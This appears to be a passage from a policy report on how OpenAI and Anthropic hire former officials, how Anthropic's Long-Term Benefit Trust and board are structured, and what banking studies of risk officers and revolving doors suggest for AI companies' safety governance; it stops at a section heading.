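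Timing offers a simpler explanation for why the two companies have hired so many more officials from the Biden administration than from Trump's. Nearly all of Biden's political appointees lost their jobs in January 2025, just as AI companies were expanding quickly, while most Trump officials still have theirs. The difference in numbers is therefore weak evidence of which party the companies prefer. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* also notes that Anthropic uses lobbying firms linked to each party. The company's national security advisory council includes former officials from the Biden administration and Trump's first term.

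If White House pressure were the main reason the companies hired Trump officials, Anthropic should have hired more of them than OpenAI, because it faced far more pressure. The known counts, at least two and at least three, are too small and uncertain to test this. Lobbying spending fits the theory better, since Anthropic spent considerably more than OpenAI.

Both careful and careless companies need to understand a powerful and unpredictable government, so hiring former officials is very weak evidence of how careful a company is.

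The officials, too, may be following power. Nie Duncan said that people who want to shape the governance of AI can often achieve more inside one of these companies than in government, and Ball's reason for going was similar. The government loses expertise when they leave. When Lind was planning to leave in June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that his departure would further deplete the administration's technical expertise. Ball told his Harvard audience that he expects much of AI governance to be "built in a state of crisis." In a crisis, officials with little expertise of their own would have to rely heavily on what the companies tell them.

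## Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar: from overseeing Anthropic to working for it

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar came to his job at Anthropic from the company's own system of oversight, while most of the former officials at OpenAI and Anthropic came from governments that regulate the companies or buy from them. He joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust in January 2026 and left it in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, reporting to its president, Daniela Amodei.

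As a trustee, Cuéllar helped choose the directors who supervise Amodei and the other executives, and he now works under Amodei. If trustees can hope for good jobs at Anthropic, they have a reason to go easy on the people who could hire them.

### How the Trust works

The Trust has five seats, and its members cannot have a financial stake in Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. When the Trust appointed Cuéllar, Anthropic (2026) said that trustees choose successors "in consultation with Anthropic," so the company has some influence over who oversees it.

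The Trust's main power comes from a special class of stock, Class T, which lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect and can remove all the directors, which pushes directors to put profit first. A director who answers to the Trust can more easily vote to delay a dangerous model.

NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trustees can't fire the chief executive themselves and have to work through the directors they elect. If they believed that Anthropic was about to release a model with weak safeguards, they could advise the company's leaders to wait. If that failed, they could urge their directors to intervene, and could replace any who refused, but the model might be out by then. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release directly.

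### How firm is the Trust's majority?

The Trust's share of the board grew in stages. In April 2026 the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis, and Anthropic announced that Trust-appointed directors now made up a majority.

That majority lasted less than six weeks. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who has followed the Trust, notes that Jay Kreps, one of its appointees, left the board on May 22. Three of the six remaining directors were Trust appointees. The LessWrong writer loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie under the rules then in force. The Trust had still not filled the seat in early October.

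Anthropic changed the arrangement when it went public. It described the new one in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the seven seats divide as follows:

| Seats | Who fills them |
|---|---|
| Three | The Trust alone |
| One | The Trust, if the board's nominating committee consents |
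| Three | Other shareholders, among whom the founders hold a majority of the votes |

The founders are likely to control the nominating committee. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Daniela Amodei can sit on it because the Trust's power over the board exempts Anthropic from the usual stock-exchange rule that such a committee be independent. Amodei, who is Cuéllar's new boss, can therefore help block the Trust's choice for the seat that could decide a close vote. Without that seat, the Trust has three of seven votes and needs support from a director it did not choose.

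The founders' voting power comes from a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, so public investors can't outvote them on those matters. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder has one vote on how to use the share. The share protects Anthropic from shareholders who want faster profits, but it doesn't protect the Trust from the founders.

A large enough majority of stockholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic included this option because the Trust was an experiment and few such designs work perfectly the first time. A good argument for it is that trustees who choose their own successors could otherwise make a serious mistake that nobody could correct. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the required majority grows over time,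 so the Trust should become harder to override as the technology becomes more powerful.

Critics wanted to know who could assemble such a majority. An early essay, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that Anthropic had never shown that the Trust could act against stockholders' wishes. The blogger thezvi read the October filing and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

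The Trust is therefore strongest when Anthropic's founders disagree with one another or want to be held back. It may gain power when the founders' special share eventually expires. For now, the trustees must rely heavily on persuasion and on their willingness to object in public, and hoping for a job at Anthropic could make them less willing to object.

### What Cuéllar brought, and what the new job allows

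Cuéllar was a justice of the California Supreme Court and then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institution with scholars in 20 countries. He had worked in three presidential administrations. With the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, he co-led a California working group on frontier AI, whose 2025 study informed the state law SB 53. In less than two years, he helped shape rules for companies like Anthropic, joined the body that oversees it and then became one of its executives.

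Cuéllar's expertise is in law and international affairs, not in testing models. Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the Trust, said in January that it needed people who understood how AI was changing relations between countries. Daniela Amodei gave a similar reason for hiring him in August, saying she could think of nobody better prepared to work with governments and civil society.

According to Anthropic, Cuéllar leads its work on policy, international engagement and relations with governments. Matt Clifford, the former British adviser, reports to him. The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* describes the company's relations with the US government as deeply strained when it appointed him, and Dastin (2026), in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*, stresses that the rules it faced were changing.

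Anthropic's description of the job doesn't include the power to approve or stop a model, which belongs to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Cuéllar had more formal influence over safety as a trustee, because the Trust appoints directors to Anthropic's board and has a say over outside reviews of the company's risk reports.

He could still affect safety through the laws that Anthropic supports. He has advised a state on AI law, so he may be able to help turn Dario Amodei's proposals for regulation into a bill that legislators would pass. But he could use the same skills to resist rules that Anthropic dislikes.

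Any AI company in trouble with a government would want someone with this experience, so the hire is weak evidence of how careful Anthropic is. Hiring a sitting trustee is slightly discouraging, because a company determined to protect the Trust's independence would have had good reason to look elsewhere first.

### Why a future job can weaken an overseer

The Trust bars its members from holding a financial stake in Anthropic to keep them impartial, but a possible job there gives them one. For example, a hypothetical trustee might see a 10% chance that Anthropic will one day offer them a job worth $3 million more than their alternatives. If a public fight with the company's leaders would end that chance, starting one would cost the trustee an expected $300,000.

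This can happen without anyone promising anything. The trustee may not even notice the effect, because it is easy to find good reasons to avoid a quarrel.

Cuéllar probably did not join the Trust to get a job at Anthropic, because in January he expected to leave Carnegie in July and return to Stanford University to lead a research center and a scholarship program. The Stanford positions also meant he had less to lose from a dispute with Anthropic than someone who needed work.

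The timing is more awkward, because Cuéllar was still a trustee in July, when the Trust appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Anthropic announced Cuéllar's new job on August 4. Talks about such a senior post probably began while he was still overseeing the company. In its announcement, Anthropic did not say when the talks started or whether he recused himself from the Trust's business during them.

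It is also hard to judge how strict he was as a trustee, because Anthropic's announcements do not describe how he voted or what he advised. The Trust left Kreps's seat on the board empty for the last ten weeks of Cuéllar's time as a trustee, which left it without a majority. That could be a sign of leniency, but finding a director for a company about to go public may take a long time. The seat also stayed empty after he left, so the delay is poor evidence about him.

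Alternatively, he may have been sympathetic to Anthropic from the start. When he joined the Trust, he praised the company's leaders for their "genuine commitment" to thinking about how their work affects society. An overseer who already trusts a company may be lenient without any thought of working there. Companies also tend to hire people they get along with, so trustees who become executives will probably be the friendlier ones, even if the prospect of a job never changes anyone's behavior.

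On the other hand, Anthropic gained an executive who had spent half a year on a body devoted to the company's mission. Cuéllar should know what worries the trustees, and could raise those concerns when the company decides which laws to support. When he joined, he said there was "no more consequential place" to shape how democracies govern AI. Dean Ball gave much the same reason for joining OpenAI.

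But Anthropic could have hired a diplomat who had never served on the Trust and taught that person about its mission. Even if Cuéllar's own judgment was never affected, the harm to the Trust is harder to undo, because every present and future trustee now knows that the position can lead to a senior job at the company.

A waiting period between the two jobs would reduce the problem, because a trustee could not count on a post still being open a year later. Anthropic did not mention one in its announcement, and it is unclear whether any rule required one. Such a requirement would naturally belong in the Trust's rules, but they were not public in early October, according to loops.

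One model is Britain's three-month wait for former Cabinet ministers. A very long wait would be hard to justify for people who serve one-year terms and could discourage good candidates. Even a short wait and a published account of when the job talks began would have answered some of the obvious questions about Cuéllar's move.

### Who took the empty seat

Anthropic said the Trust would choose Cuéllar's successor through its normal process. In October the Trust appointed Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, to one of two open seats, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). The Trust had already been one member short in July, when Anthropic said it planned to add another trustee, according to NDTV Profit's *Former Fed Chairman Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust*. Kahn therefore counted Cuéllar's seat as still vacant on October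 21, eleven weeks after Anthropic announced his new job.

The other trustees at the time were Shah, who runs a global health nonprofit; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; and Bernanke. Shah is the only one of the original five trustees, who included Paul Christiano, still on the board.

Before Stubbs joined, Kingston worried that the Trust had people who understood foreign policy and economic disruption but too few who understood loss of control. Bernanke had at least endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about that danger. Thezvi makes a similar complaint, calling the Trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Cuéllar's departure did not cause this weakness, since he was not a safety researcher either. A trustee with a technical background might be better at telling when the company's reassurances were wrong.

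### Chris Liddell and the board

Chris Liddell moved in the other direction, from government and business into a role overseeing Anthropic. He had served in Donald Trump's first White House and had been chief financial officer of Microsoft, General Motors and International Paper. Anthropic (2026) announced on February 13 that he had joined its board, but did not say who chose him.

The Trust probably appointed Liddell. Anthropic said in April that the Trust's appointees held a majority of the board, which meant at least four of the seven seats. Three of those appointees were Kreps, Narasimhan and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. Loops infers that Liddell was the fourth, assuming that shareholders had elected the other three directors, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi.

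Kingston first reached the same conclusion but later thought it more likely that Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei as the Trust's appointee. If so, the independent majority announced in April included the company's president. Liddell is the simpler explanation, though neither writer cites a document naming him as the Trust's choice.

Liddell's appointment could easily look political, and Cailian Press counted him among the former Trump officials at Anthropic. Daniela Amodei said Anthropic wanted his judgment and his experience of technology, public service and governance. Both explanations are plausible. His finance background may also have mattered, since Anthropic was months away from selling shares to the public. If the Trust chose him, it is less likely that he was appointed simply because the company's executives wanted an ally in Washington, though they may have welcomed one.

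Liddell now has a more direct role in safety than Cuéllar does. The Standard reports that Liddell and Narasimhan are the members of the board's safety and risk committee. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines, so he knows how to show a regulator that a product is safe. Liddell has managed the finances of very large companies. Neither comes from AI research, so they will need Anthropic's staff or outside experts to tell them when a model is dangerous.

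## What studies of banks and regulators found about similar hires

OpenAI and Anthropic have hired too few people like Chris Liddell and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, and most of them too recently, to show whether such appointments make a company safer. Banks offer a larger sample. Many have appointed chief risk officers, who are responsible for identifying and challenging a company's risks, and many have hired former regulators. Researchers have compared these banks with others before, during and after the financial crisis of 2007–2008.

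Banks that gave their risk managers high standing suffered smaller losses on their worst days. The job title alone did little to reduce those losses and may even have encouraged risk-taking. Former officials seem to bring their employers expertise and connections, in proportions that depend on the job.

### Risk officers and risky derivatives

After a series of scandals around 2000, the US government introduced new rules to restrain risk-taking by banks. Many banks responded by appointing chief risk officers. Their holdings of new and complex derivatives then soared. (A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as a loan or a currency.)

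Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) argued in *The Hazards of Expert Control* that the new risk officers had encouraged banks to use riskier derivatives. They studied the derivatives held by the 157 largest US banks between 1995 and 2010. According to the University of Toronto, where Pernell worked, banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to use the riskiest kinds, including credit derivatives and swaps. They were no more likely to use futures and forwards, which are older and safer. A bank that was just expanding its trading business would probably have bought more of both kinds.

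The researchers suggest two reasons. One is that risk managers had changed their goal. They lost influence during the boom of the 1990s, when few people feared a catastrophe, and began to present themselves as experts in making money from risk. They now sought the highest "risk-adjusted return," meaning the most profit for each unit of risk.

An invented example shows how this can endanger a bank. One trade should earn $2 million, give or take $1 million, or $2 for each dollar of risk. Another should earn $9 million, give or take $4 million, or $2.25 for each dollar of risk. A risk officer who wants the best ratio will recommend the second trade, even though it carries four times the uncertainty.

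The other reason is moral licensing, the idea from psychology that people who have done something good may feel freer to do something doubtful afterwards. *Licensing via Credentials*, a replication of an early experiment on the subject, describes restaurants enforcing a dress code. They were more likely to turn away a Black couple who broke it if they had already turned away a white couple for the same reason, because the first refusal made the second look fair. In theory, the effect is greatest when people can interpret the later act in more than one way.

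Pernell and her colleagues apply this to whole organizations. In their account, appointing a risk officer counts as the bank's good deed, so the managers of its trading desks police their own behavior less carefully. Derivatives suit the theory well because a trader can describe the same contract as protection against a loss or as a bet.

Pernell has also given a simpler explanation, that other managers assumed somebody else was now dealing with risk. This doesn't require them to feel morally entitled to anything. Records of a bank's derivatives can't show which of these thoughts its managers had, if either, so licensing remains a plausible interpretation of the pattern.

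Neither explanation easily accounts for Canada, where many banks also appointed chief risk officers before the crisis but had far less trouble with derivatives. Pernell wonders whether Canadian risk officers had different aims or whether chief executives and investors controlled them better.

### What strong risk management looked like

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, reached a more favorable conclusion by asking how much standing a bank gave its risk managers. They studied 72 listed US bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the assets in the American banking system at the end of 2007. From each company's annual filings, they recorded six things:

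- whether it had a chief risk officer or an equivalent
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives
- how the risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in banking or finance
- whether the committee met more often than the average for all the banks

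They combined the answers into a single index and used a statistical method to choose the weights, so that they did not have to judge which items mattered most.

Their main measure of danger was "tail risk," the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 13 days. The average bank's tail risk was 4.7%. A rise of one standard deviation in the index, a typical difference between banks, went with a tail risk 5.4% lower in one comparison and 13.2% lower when the researchers compared each bank with itself in other years. The average loss on those days would shrink from 4.7% to between 4.1% and 4.4%. That is a worthwhile improvement, but the share prices of banks with excellent risk managers still fell sharply on their worst days.

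Banks that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans, better profits and lower tail risk during the crisis years of 2007 and 2008.

Having a chief risk officer can't explain much of this, because by 2008 every bank in the sample had someone whom Ellul and Yerramilli counted as one. The person's rank and pay varied, as did the quality of the board committee. Over the whole period, the risk officer was among the five highest-paid executives in only about a fifth of the yearly records.

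Differences in what the two studies examined partly reconcile their findings. Pernell and her colleagues examined whether a bank had a risk officer, while Ellul and Yerramilli examined how much the bank's structure supported one. They also measured different results. In the crisis years, banks with a higher index did not hold significantly more or fewer derivatives for trading after the researchers accounted for bank size. A bank can hold many derivatives and still limit its losses if some of them offset others.

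Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with strong risk management had higher share returns in 2007 and 2008, but they found no such link in ordinary years. Investors seem to have paid little attention to risk management until the crisis, so cautious banks got no visible reward from the stock market during the boom.

### Which came first, the officer or the risk?

Both studies face the problem of reverse causation. A bank may appoint a risk officer because its risks are growing, in which case the officer did not cause them.

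Suppose that 10 banks plan to expand into risky derivatives and 10 do not. Eight of the first group appoint a risk officer to prepare, and two of the second group appoint one for other reasons. Eight of the 10 banks with a risk officer then expand, compared with two of the 10 without one. A researcher who saw only these results would find that banks with risk officers were four times as likely to expand, even if no risk officer had changed any bank's decision.

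Ellul and Yerramilli did find that banks tended to have stronger risk management if they had less capital, larger derivatives businesses, or chief executives whose pay rewarded a volatile share price. That pattern alone would make strong risk managers look dangerous. But after allowing for these differences, they found that stronger risk management was associated with lower risk, so this kind of reverse causation can't explain their result.

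But a cautious bank might both take fewer risks and give its risk managers more power. Ellul and Yerramilli looked for evidence of this after the Russian financial crisis of 1998, which hurt some American banks badly. The banks that suffered most had weaker risk management than other banks in the following years and improved it no faster, whereas they should have strengthened it most if banks adjusted their risk management to the risks they faced. This suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is hard to change, even after a crisis, and that a powerful risk officer is partly a sign of a bank that was already careful.

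Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests to check whether the link was causal. One used changes in risk management at similar banks, because a bank may copy its peers for reasons unrelated to its own risks. This helps, although similar banks may all be reacting to the same danger. The researchers concluded that changes in banks' appetite for risk could not explain their whole result, but they accepted that the effects of risk appetite and risk management are very difficult to separate.

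In signaling theory, a strong risk officer can be evidence that a company is careful even if the officer changes nothing. That is enough for someone trying to identify careful companies, but a lawmaker thinking of requiring every company to have one needs to know whether the officer makes a difference.

### What happened when the law required risk officers

After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and the rules that followed required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. Some banks already met these requirements. In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) compared these banks with the rest to test whether the requirements worked.

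The researchers collected data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015 and measured risk mainly by how much a bank's share price moved from day to day. They compared the change in risk at banks that had to appoint somebody with the change at banks that already had somebody. If risk fell by the same amount in both groups, the appointments probably did not cause the fall.

Risk fell after the law at both kinds of bank. Requiring banks to create a committee made no detectable difference. Banks that had to appoint a risk officer ended up with more risk than the comparison predicted, by 23% of the typical level.

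That last number comes from only four banks, which the researchers compared with 19 that already had a risk officer. Risk at those 19 had risen more sharply during the crisis, so it had further to fall afterwards. That could make the other four look worse by comparison even if they had done nothing wrong. When the researchers left out 2008 and 2009, the apparent harm was no longer statistically significant.

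The researchers concluded that neither requirement had a significant effect on risk. With four banks, they could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and they said their results could not settle whether a bank that freely chooses a risk committee becomes safer. One explanation they offered, which Ellul and Yerramilli had considered earlier, is that banks may appoint risk officers to satisfy the authorities but give the officers no power.

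| Study | Banks | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pernell and colleagues | 157, from 1995 to 2010 | Banks with and without a chief risk officer | Banks with one made more use of the riskiest derivatives |
| Ellul and Yerramilli | 72, from 1995 to 2010 | Banks with stronger and weaker risk management | Stronger banks had smaller losses on their worst days |
| Balasubramanyan and colleagues | 94, from 2005 to 2015 | Banks the law forced to change and banks that already complied | Forced changes did not reliably reduce risk |

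The studies also use different definitions of a risk officer. Balasubramanyan and colleagues required the word "risk" in the person's title. They point out that Ellul and Yerramilli also accepted a chief compliance officer with responsibility for the whole company. OpenAI's Scott Schools might qualify under the broader definition but would not under the narrower one.

An earlier study by Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, which Balasubramanyan and her colleagues summarize, supports the idea that the details of the job matter. It found that banks whose risk officer reported to the board had better share returns in 2007 and 2008, though having a risk committee made no difference.

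### What investors made of the appointments

Share prices are another kind of evidence, because they show what investors think of an appointment when they first hear of it. Researchers compare a company's share price after the announcement with the price they would expect from movements in the wider market or industry.

*Information Conveyed in Hiring Announcements of Senior Executives Overseeing Enterprise-Wide Risk Management* (Beasley, Pagach and Warr, 2007) examined how investors reacted when companies appointed executives to oversee all of their risks. Investors did not treat such an appointment as good or bad news in itself, and their reaction depended heavily on the characteristics of the company. There was a good theoretical reason to expect them to be unenthusiastic, because shareholders can protect themselves against one company's misfortunes by owning shares in many others, which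 is cheaper than paying for a risk department at each.

Pagach and Warr later looked for longer-term effects at 106 companies that had announced a chief risk officer. Some had steadier earnings afterwards, but most other measures barely changed. Pagach and Warr acknowledged that their tests might have been too weak to detect an effect.

Investors reacted more favorably to former regulators. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) studied financial firms that hired people from the Federal Reserve, the Securities and Exchange Commission and other US agencies between 2001 and 2015. The number of top executives per firm with such experience rose by 24% over that period. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* found that 31% of the 994 firms in its sample had at least one former regulator among their directors or senior executives.

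On the day a firm announced that it had hired a former regulator, its shares rose by an average of 0.6 percentage points more than its industry's, or 0.8 points if the hire was a director or one of the three most senior executives. For a firm worth $10 billion, 0.6% is $60 million, far more than almost any executive's salary. Investors evidently expected former regulators to be useful, but we can't tell from the share price whether they expected the new executive to make the firm safer or to get it better treatment from the government.

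### Schooling and favors

Researchers have two main accounts of why firms want former regulators. In the "favor" account, officials go easy on companies that might employ them later, and the job is their reward. In the "schooling" account, officials build up expertise in the rules, and companies pay for it.

The accounts predict different behavior from people still in government. An official hoping for a reward should be lenient, while one hoping to sell expertise has reason to be strict and to work on complicated rules, because companies will then need someone who understands them.

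Lucca, Seru and Trebbi studied banking regulators and concluded that their results fit schooling better than an exchange of favors. Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang followed the careers of senior federal regulators in many fields and found that those who moved between government and business issued more enforcement actions and handled more rules, and more complex ones, than those who did not.

This is fairly strong evidence against the simplest version of the favor account, in which every official who plans to leave government becomes lenient. It is weaker evidence about individual cases, because an official can be strict with an industry in general and lenient with the one company that has hinted at a job. Ambitious people may also be both more active regulators and more attractive to employers, regardless of their career plans.

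Schooling also has a drawback. Inside knowledge of complex rules makes a regulator more appealing to a bank, according to Chicago Booth Review's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* (2014), so the regulator has little reason to keep the rules simple. A large company can hire a specialist to deal with complex rules, but a small competitor may not be able to.

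Shive and Forster's findings about what happened after the hire also favor schooling. In the following quarter, several measures of the firm's risk fell and it did more to manage its risks. These changes were greatest when the new executive came from a prudential regulator, which monitors whether financial firms are taking too much risk. We would expect this if the executives were applying what they knew. But a quarter is a short time for one executive to change a large firm, and some firms may have decided to reduce their risks before looking for someone to help, which would again be reverse causation.

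*How firms, bureaucrats, and ministries benefit from the revolving door* (Incerti, 2025) lists four earlier studies that support the idea that regulators favor future employers, and one that supports the idea that regulators are strict to impress them. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) argues that the debate has been too binary because the revolving door covers several different practices. That seems right, since a bank examiner and a trade negotiator can offer future employers different things.

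### What connections are worth

Both accounts mainly concern what officials do before they leave. Former officials can also be valuable because of whom they know. Studies of lobbying can separate the value of these contacts from that of expertise unusually cleanly, because a lobbyist's contact can suddenly lose power.

Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) studied lobbyists who had once worked for members of the US Congress. As Incerti recounts, they found that the revenue these lobbyists brought in fell sharply when their former boss left office. Since the departure didn't change how well the lobbyists understood Congress, clients had apparently been paying largely for access to that politician.

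The same reasoning can apply to the 36 former senior Biden officials at OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of their White House contacts lost their jobs when Biden's term ended, so those contacts should have been worth much less by the time the companies were employing the officials. Expertise is therefore a more likely motive than it would be if Biden were still president, unless the companies expect the same people to return to power.

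Incerti's own study covers Japan, where senior civil servants usually retire at about 60 and then take another job. This well-established practice is called *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven." Since 2008 the law has required former officials to report these jobs. Incerti used the reports to record every first job after government from 2009 to 2019, so the study isn't limited to cases that attracted attention.

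There were 6,126 moves to for-profit companies and 6,314 to nonprofits or public corporations. Among vice ministers and assistant vice ministers, 51% went to publicly traded companies, compared with 31% of lower-ranking officials.

Incerti then examined what employers gained from hiring former officials. Companies that hire them are older and larger than others and already have about 12 times as much debt from public sources, so he matched each one with similar companies that had not hired an official and compared how their government loans changed. Loans to the hiring companies grew more, mainly when the official came from one of the powerful economic ministries. Nonprofits with former officials in charge received more valuable government contracts, and those contracts showed signs of financial irregularities that he did not find at comparable nonprofits.

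Expertise does not convincingly explain these gains. Japanese officials are usually generalists, and the executives and officials Incerti interviewed tended to say that former bureaucrats had useful connections but lacked technical or managerial skill.

Incerti also shows that governments can have their own reasons to let officials leave for outside jobs. Japanese ministries pay less than private employers, and the promise of a good job later helps them recruit. Nonprofits that depend on government money provide many of those jobs for officials whom companies do not want. The same argument might apply to CAISI, the US testing agency. A young researcher may be more willing to accept a government salary if the position could lead to a job at OpenAI or Anthropic, and a long ban on such moves would remove that incentive.

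### Influence over AI rules in public and in private

Companies can influence policy by supplying the information that governments rely on, as well as by hiring former officials. Some scholars worry about "information capture," in which companies gain control of a decision by overwhelming officials with technical material.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in public comments on AI policy. US agencies must usually invite comments before they make a rule, and anyone can respond. The researchers gathered 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from 10 federal agencies. They used a language model to extract the evidence each comment cited, and checked the model's accuracy against comments that people had labeled.

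Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources than businesses did in public comments of the same length. The researchers found little support for the idea that such comments alone give companies control over what regulators know.

The word "alone" matters because the study could not observe private conversations, and a company that can explain its position to an official privately has less need to cite evidence in a public comment. The study also measured what people cited, but not what agencies did with it. Tran and her colleagues note that earlier research on other subjects found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. The new study's findings may make private access look more important, since companies do not seem to use public comments to press their advantage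 in information.

### What carries over to AI companies

The clearest lesson from banking is to look beyond job titles. With small changes, Ellul and Yerramilli's six questions suit an AI company quite well. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for example, would do better on expertise than Anthropic's equivalent board committee. But the banking studies did not measure a power as strong as the Responsible Scaling Officer's right to withhold approval of a model, so they may understate what such an officer could achieve.

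Moral licensing could also occur at AI companies. Sam Altman was being polite when he said he would sleep better after hiring Dylan Scandinaro as head of preparedness, but if a whole company relaxed in that way, the appointment could make it less safe. This partly supports OpenAI's decision to spread safety work across its departments, because developers who work beside safety staff may find it harder to think of risk as somebody else's job. But the same decision could weaken the kind of central, high-ranking risk function that did well in Ellul and Yerramilli's study. Banking research does not show which effect would be larger.

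Reverse causation is at least as serious a problem for AI. Companies create safety posts as their models become more dangerous, so a company with many safety executives may face greater risks. OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness while it faced lawsuits over ChatGPT and was building models that could attack computer systems.

Researchers have tried to work this out for banks, but they can't yet do so for AI because there are too few companies and too few disasters. Suppose there are six frontier companies, three with a strong risk officer and three without. If exactly three had a serious incident, there would be a one in 20 chance that they were the three without a strong officer, even if the officers made no difference. For banks, researchers have daily share prices and decades of records on bad loans.

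A bank's risk officer is also backed by capital, money from shareholders that banks must hold to absorb losses before depositors are hurt. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with more capital tended to have weaker risk management, as if one could partly replace the other. AI companies have no comparable protection against a catastrophe, so they depend more on the people responsible for preventing one.

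Shive and Forster found that risk fell when regulated firms hired former regulators, but they did not find the same fall at unregulated firms. This may be because banks also have supervisors who can inspect their books and order changes. If so, the study's most encouraging result may not apply to AI companies, because the American agency that tests their models has no power to stop a release.

The measures of success also differ. For a bank, tail risk means a loss to shareholders, so a risk officer who reduces it serves the bank's owners. An AI risk officer could protect the share price and still miss the dangers that safety frameworks exist to prevent.

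The research on connections probably applies better to AI companies, because it depends on the power of governments rather than on records of past losses. In Japan, the officials who brought the largest benefits came from ministries that controlled money and industrial policy. By the same logic, an AI company should gain most from recruits who know the officials deciding which customers can use its newest models.

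## What laws and outside ratings require of a company's risk officers

The bank studies suggest that a risk officer's standing matters more than the title. A new employee's biography doesn't show who manages severe risks at an AI company, who challenges those managers or who audits the work. Outsiders can now check some of this, because laws call for written answers and independent raters look for them.

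The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk," which in practice means the most advanced models on the EU market. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that gives companies one way to meet those duties. CSET, the Georgetown research center, called the code's safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

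### Four responsibilities in the EU code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) divides the work of managing severe risks into four responsibilities and gives examples of who might hold each.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Example in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company manages risk | A risk or audit committee of the board |
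| Ownership | Managing the risks that a model creates | Head of research or head of product |
| Support and monitoring | Assessing risks and checking how the owners handle them | Chief risk officer, or a vice president for the safety framework |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the whole system works | Chief audit executive or head of internal audit |

Companies can use other titles, and small ones can use simpler arrangements. But at a large company, the executive who supports and monitors risk management must not also run research or product development. Otherwise the same person would be trying to launch a model and judging whether it was safe.

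The code also asks companies to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) would match the code's example of oversight. It might do less well on resources, because its members are part-time and have no known staff of their own.

### Three lines of defense in one release

This division closely follows the "three lines of defense," a model that banks and other large companies have long used. The first line takes and manages risks, the second challenges how the first manages them, and the third audits both. The board supervises all three.

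Suppose a company wants to release a model that is good at finding flaws in software. Its rules allow a release only if the safeguards block at least 95% of attempts to use the model for hacking. The product team, in the first line, makes 1,000 attempts and gets through 20 times, a 2% failure rate, so it recommends a launch.

The chief risk officer, in the second line, suspects that the team's attackers were not very skilled. Specialists make another 1,000 attempts and 150 succeed, so the safeguards fail 15% of the time. The risk officer asks for a delay. The product team can improve the safeguards or argue that the second test was unrealistic, but it can no longer rely on its own result alone.

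The auditors, in the third line, examine how the company reached its decision. They might find that someone raised the permitted failure rate from 5% to 15% after seeing the second result. They would report this to the board, because executives who wanted the launch might prefer not to disclose it.

The three lines protect the company much better if they work independently. If each misses one serious fault in five, the chance that all three miss a given serious fault is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. But if the second and third lines only read the product team's test results, they will probably miss whatever that team missed, and the chance stays close to 20%.

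The model is harder to apply to Anthropic. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, could not tell whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer belonged to the first line or the second. The officer approves releases, which is a first-line decision, but also oversees compliance with the company's policy, which is closer to second-line work.

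In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. If he still holds it, the person with the main power to stop a model also has a senior role in research. That gives the officer unusual standing, which the bank studies favor, but little distance from the people building the models. Kaplan also owned about 242 million Anthropic shares at the end of September 2026, according to Financial Express. To fit the EU code's example, Anthropic would need another executive to monitor the risks.

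OpenAI has a similar problem because Mia Glaese is in charge of both research and safety. Its chief compliance officer could provide some independent monitoring.

### What California requires

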